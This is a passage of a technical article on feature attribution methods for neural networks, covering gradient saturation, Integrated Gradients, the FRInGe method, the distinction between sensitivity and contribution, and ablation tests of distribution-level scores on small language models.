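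Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for this problem in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They differentiated the probability of the top class and scored each pixel by adding the absolute derivatives over its three colour channels. For a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of or above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997.

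They then took 30 random photographs and multiplied every pixel by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off in all 30, by about α = 0.2 in most of them. A flat curve shows only that brightening all the pixels together no longer changes the probability, since the effects of individual pixels could cancel. But for the camera photograph, they also plotted the average size of the derivatives, which was close to zero near full brightness.

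The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too. Differentiating the logits avoids the saturation that the softmax adds, but not saturation from earlier in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the derivatives of important inputs are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned to use those inputs well. If so, a small derivative may mean that the network relies confidently on an input.

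### Integrated Gradients

Their remedy was to collect derivatives along a path instead of at one point. The user first chooses a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that set out the method in its standard form, suggests a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for each word of a text. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, differentiates the chosen output F at many points along the way, averages the derivatives for each input, and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

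IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the saturated example, let the baseline be x_1 = 0, x_2 = 0. As x_1 rises from 0 to 2, the derivative of the logit difference with respect to x_1 is 12 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 6, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x_1 a score of 12. The derivative with respect to x_2 is 1 throughout, so its score is 1. The scores add up to 13, the rise in the logit difference from −6 to 7. The scores sum to the change in the output for any path and any smooth output, a property called completeness. For the probability of class 1, the scores are 0.956 for x_1 and 0.040 for x_2.

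Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example from a small language model, which assigned "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The derivative-based score for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated gradient was 0.66.

They also compared the two methods on photographs. Blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, a tenth of the image, lowered the probability of the top class more on average across 150 images when Integrated Gradients chose the pixels. Another test used 100 images in which people had drawn a box around the object. Integrated Gradients put a larger share of its scores inside the box in 82 of these images, and the average difference in share was 8.4 percentage points.

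The baseline can distort these scores. If an input already has its baseline value, x_i − x′_i is zero and so is its score. With a black baseline, a black region of an X-ray therefore always scores zero, even if the network bases its diagnosis on that region being black.

### Combining classes along a path

Integrated Gradients explains one output at a time, so each input to a classifier with K classes still gets K scores. For softmax probabilities, each input's K scores sum to zero, because the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to that input sum to zero at every point on the path. Averaging the derivatives over the path and multiplying by x_i − x′_i keeps the sum at zero.

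The small worked network shows this. If the baseline is zero for both inputs, all three classes start with a probability of one third. Moving to x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0.5 gives:

| | x_1 | x_2 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.106 | 0.189 | 0.295 |
| Class 2 | 0.068 | −0.170 | −0.102 |
| Class 3 | −0.174 | −0.019 | −0.193 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Getting a single score for each input still requires a rule for combining the values. Adding the absolute values gives 0.348 for x_1 and 0.378 for x_2. These scores are much closer together than those from Ruck's sum (0.241 and 0.758), mainly because x_1 is twice as far from the baseline as x_2.

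Integrating derivatives along a path does help if the output to be explained already describes the whole distribution. One such output is the KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction at each point on the path. Its derivative is useless as a local score because it is zero at the actual input, but it isn't zero along the rest of the path. In the small network, the divergence falls from 0.193 at the baseline to zero at the actual input. Integrated Gradients attributes 47% of this fall to x_1 and 53% to x_2. This requires no rule for combining classes, but the result still depends on the baseline.

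### FRInGe

FRInGe (Martino and Tschiatschek, May 2026) chooses the path by its effect on the predicted distribution. The path starts at the actual image and moves toward a prediction that gives every class the same probability. This prediction represents the absence of information, so the user doesn't need to pick a baseline image.

The route between the two distributions is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, which for small changes is the distance given by Fisher information. To find this route, FRInGe takes the square root of each probability. The probabilities sum to one, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, where the shortest route between two points is an arc of a great circle. Squaring the coordinates of any point on the arc gives a distribution again. For the small network, the route from (0.629, 0.231, 0.140) to three equal probabilities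 has its midpoint at (0.481, 0.287, 0.232).

FRInGe places waypoints along this route and changes the image step by step so that the prediction follows them. It uses the input Fisher information to choose the direction of each step, limits how far the prediction and the pixels may move, and penalises speckled changes to the image. At every step, it multiplies the derivative of one class's logit by the change in each pixel, and adds up the results. The distributions determine only the path, and the scores explain a single logit, so FRInGe does not introduce a new way to combine the classes.

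Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image networks. The insertion test restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of their scores, and a good ranking makes the class's probability rise quickly. The deletion test blurs the pixels in the same order, so a lower result is better. A third measure, MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the probability. The results for ResNet-18 include BlurIG, which integrates derivatives while gradually blurring the image, and FRInGe-B, the faster version that merges all classes except the one to be explained:

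| Method | Insertion | Deletion | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.443 |
| BlurIG | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.577 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.597 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.095 | 0.601 |

FRInGe had a higher MAS insertion score than the other ten methods on five of the six networks, but BlurIG did best on ordinary insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that BlurIG may have had an advantage because the tests also blur the image.

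FRInGe-B beat the full version on insertion and deletion for five of the six networks. Keeping a separate probability for each of the other classes therefore did little to improve the ranking of pixels, at least when the aim was to explain one class. Smoothing also accounts for some of FRInGe's success, since versions without it did worse on all these measures.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Defenders of derivatives reply that the saturated example confuses two questions. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the two questions with a person who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. After ten years, each dollar in the first is worth $1.05 and each dollar in the second is worth $10, so the person has $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000.

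The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so someone with another dollar to invest should choose the second investment. Most of the $115,000 came from the first, however, so ranking the investments by contribution gives the opposite order. Both rankings are correct. Higgs and colleagues draw the same distinction between derivatives and contributions.

On this view, the zero derivative for x_1 in the saturated example correctly describes the effect of small changes. A doctor who wants to know whether a slight measurement error could alter the diagnosis needs this derivative, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the measurement was unnecessary.

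Contribution scores fail in the opposite way when people use them to predict the effects of small changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and that score each input as if it were alone when the inputs act independently. They prove that, for reasonably flexible networks, no such method can guarantee better predictions than guessing of how the output responds near a data point.

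With only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the output at the data point minus the output at the baseline. If the output rises steeply as the input increases from the baseline, then starts to fall before the data point but is still above its baseline value there, the score is positive even though raising the input further would lower the output. The derivative at the data point has the correct sign, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to distinguish a sensitive input from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough.

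Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether a score could predict the direction of the response or whether it would be unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Derivatives could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method, including derivatives, was close to guessing. The proof for very small changes therefore doesn't guarantee much about a change of 10%, let alone the removal of an input. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

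### Ablation tests on language models

An ablation test removes the inputs that a score ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of this kind on six language models with between one and four billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from LAMBADA and 1,000 from IWSLT2017. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story, which usually requires clues from much earlier. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last token of an English translation after reading the German original.

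For each passage, they scored every token, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with vectors of zeros, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. They combined the three changes into one number, which is more negative when the removed tokens mattered more.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope score tokens by their effect on the whole output distribution. Fisher Scope follows the direction in the final hidden state that changes the distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the length of the final hidden state, which multiplies all the logits and so controls how sharply the distribution peaks. It scores each token by the size of the derivative of that length with respect to the token's embedding.

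They compared these with Integrated Gradients, the derivative of the correct token's logit, and input times gradient, which multiplies that derivative by the token's embedding. The results on LAMBADA were:

| Model | Random removal | Integrated Gradients | Input times gradient | Logit derivative | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
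| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |

Derivatives at a single point help predict the effect of removing a token. On every model, removing the tokens that ranked highest by derivative did several times as much damage as removing random ones. Saturation may be less of a problem here than in the camera photograph, because language models often spread probability over several possible next words.

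The advantage of the distribution-level scores is real but small. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Liu and colleagues compared their best distribution-level score with the better of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. Theirs was significantly better in ten, by between 0.03 and 0.16. On LLaMA-3.2 1B and LAMBADA, the difference between Fisher Scope and input times gradient is 0.04, about 4% of input times gradient's lead over random removal. Liu and colleagues chose the best method on each side using the same passages as in the significance tests, which slightly favours their side because it had three methods to choose from and the other had two.

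Fisher Scope and the logit derivative measure the size of a derivative in the same way and differ only in the quantity they differentiate. Comparing them therefore tests the choice between one output and the whole distribution more directly than comparing Fisher Scope with input times gradient. Fisher Scope had the better average in all 12 settings, by 0.01 to 0.14, although the significance tests don't cover this pair. This doesn't prove that the rest of the distribution matters, because a single logit also includes changes common to all the logits, which Fisher Scope ignores. The derivative of the correct token's log-probability would ignore them too, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

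Liu and colleagues suggest that a score that uses the correct token need not do best on a test based on that token, because the words that change the whole distribution are also the ones on which its likely predictions depend. On LLaMA-3.2 1B and LAMBADA, they found that giving Fisher Scope up to 256 directions improved its results slightly but required one backward pass per direction.

Integrated Gradients did poorly in most settings, although its baseline of zero vectors matched the way the test removed tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of the path, where every token is close to zero and the input is unlike anything in the training data. The derivatives there were large, mostly for the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, and they dominated the average. With 20 points on the path, the method also required about 20 times as much computation as a single derivative.

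Integrated Gradients did significantly better in one setting, translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it scored −1.34 and Fisher Scope scored −1.20. The result in the remaining setting, translation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, was inconclusive. The advantage on Gemma-3 4B disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced the removed tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, with Integrated Gradients scoring −0.42 and Temperature Scope −0.48. The same change nearly erased the differences between methods on Gemma-3 1B. On LAMBADA, all five methods scored −0.80 or −0.81, compared with −0.63 for random removal. With zeros, their scores had ranged from −0.69 to −1.67.

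### The limits of ablation tests

That sensitivity to the replacement points to a general weakness, which is that removal can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a passage with a fifth of its tokens blanked out or a photograph with thousands of black pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that in their own test the probability might fall simply because the network had never seen such an image. Random removal provides a partial check, since it also makes the input unnatural, but removing a few whole phrases may confuse a model in a different way from removing scattered words. Repeating the test with several replacements, as Liu and colleagues did, shows which conclusions hold for all of them.

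Their test also tracks only the correct token, so it misses cases where removing a word shifts probability from one wrong answer to another. Fisher Scope is meant to detect such shifts, so a fairer test of it would record the KL divergence between the predictions before and after removal. And because the test removes at most a fifth of the tokens, it doesn't show whether the low-ranked ones are safe to ignore.

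Redundant inputs cause a different problem. Suppose that the logit difference is 12 × min(x_1 + x_2, 1) − 6 and that both inputs are 1. Removing either input alone has no effect, but removing both reverses the answer. Both derivatives are zero, which matches the effect of removing one input but not the effect of removing both. Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 6. These scores add up to the effect of removing both inputs but overstate the effect of removing only one.

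Ancona and colleagues observed the same conflict on an image of a handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels by Integrated Gradients and, separately, by the effect of removing each pixel alone. Removing pixels in the single-pixel order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in the Integrated Gradients order changed it more. They also proved that, for the methods they studied, the scores of every group of inputs can add up to the effect of removing that group only if the network behaves linearly, because one score per input can't account for interactions between inputs.

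When inputs are strongly correlated, the ranking may also depend on which network training produced. If two measurements are similar, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete (ordering every pair). An ablation test on one network can't reveal this instability. Simulated data with known relevant inputs, like those Song and Li used to test SurvNet, avoid some of these problems but are simpler than real data.

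### No direct comparison of the three scores

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test comparing summed absolute derivatives, loss gradients and Fisher scores on the same network with three or more classes. The closest are the three-class retinal experiment by Sengupta and Anastasio and the ablation tests by Liu and colleagues, but neither includes summed absolute derivatives or loss gradients.

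For a classifier with a few classes, all three scores are easy to calculate from the derivatives of the K class probabilities. Choosing how to measure the effect of removing an input is harder. Total variation distance suits the summed derivatives, the change in the true class's log-probability suits the loss gradient, and KL divergence suits the Fisher score. A test that used only one of these measures would favour the corresponding score.
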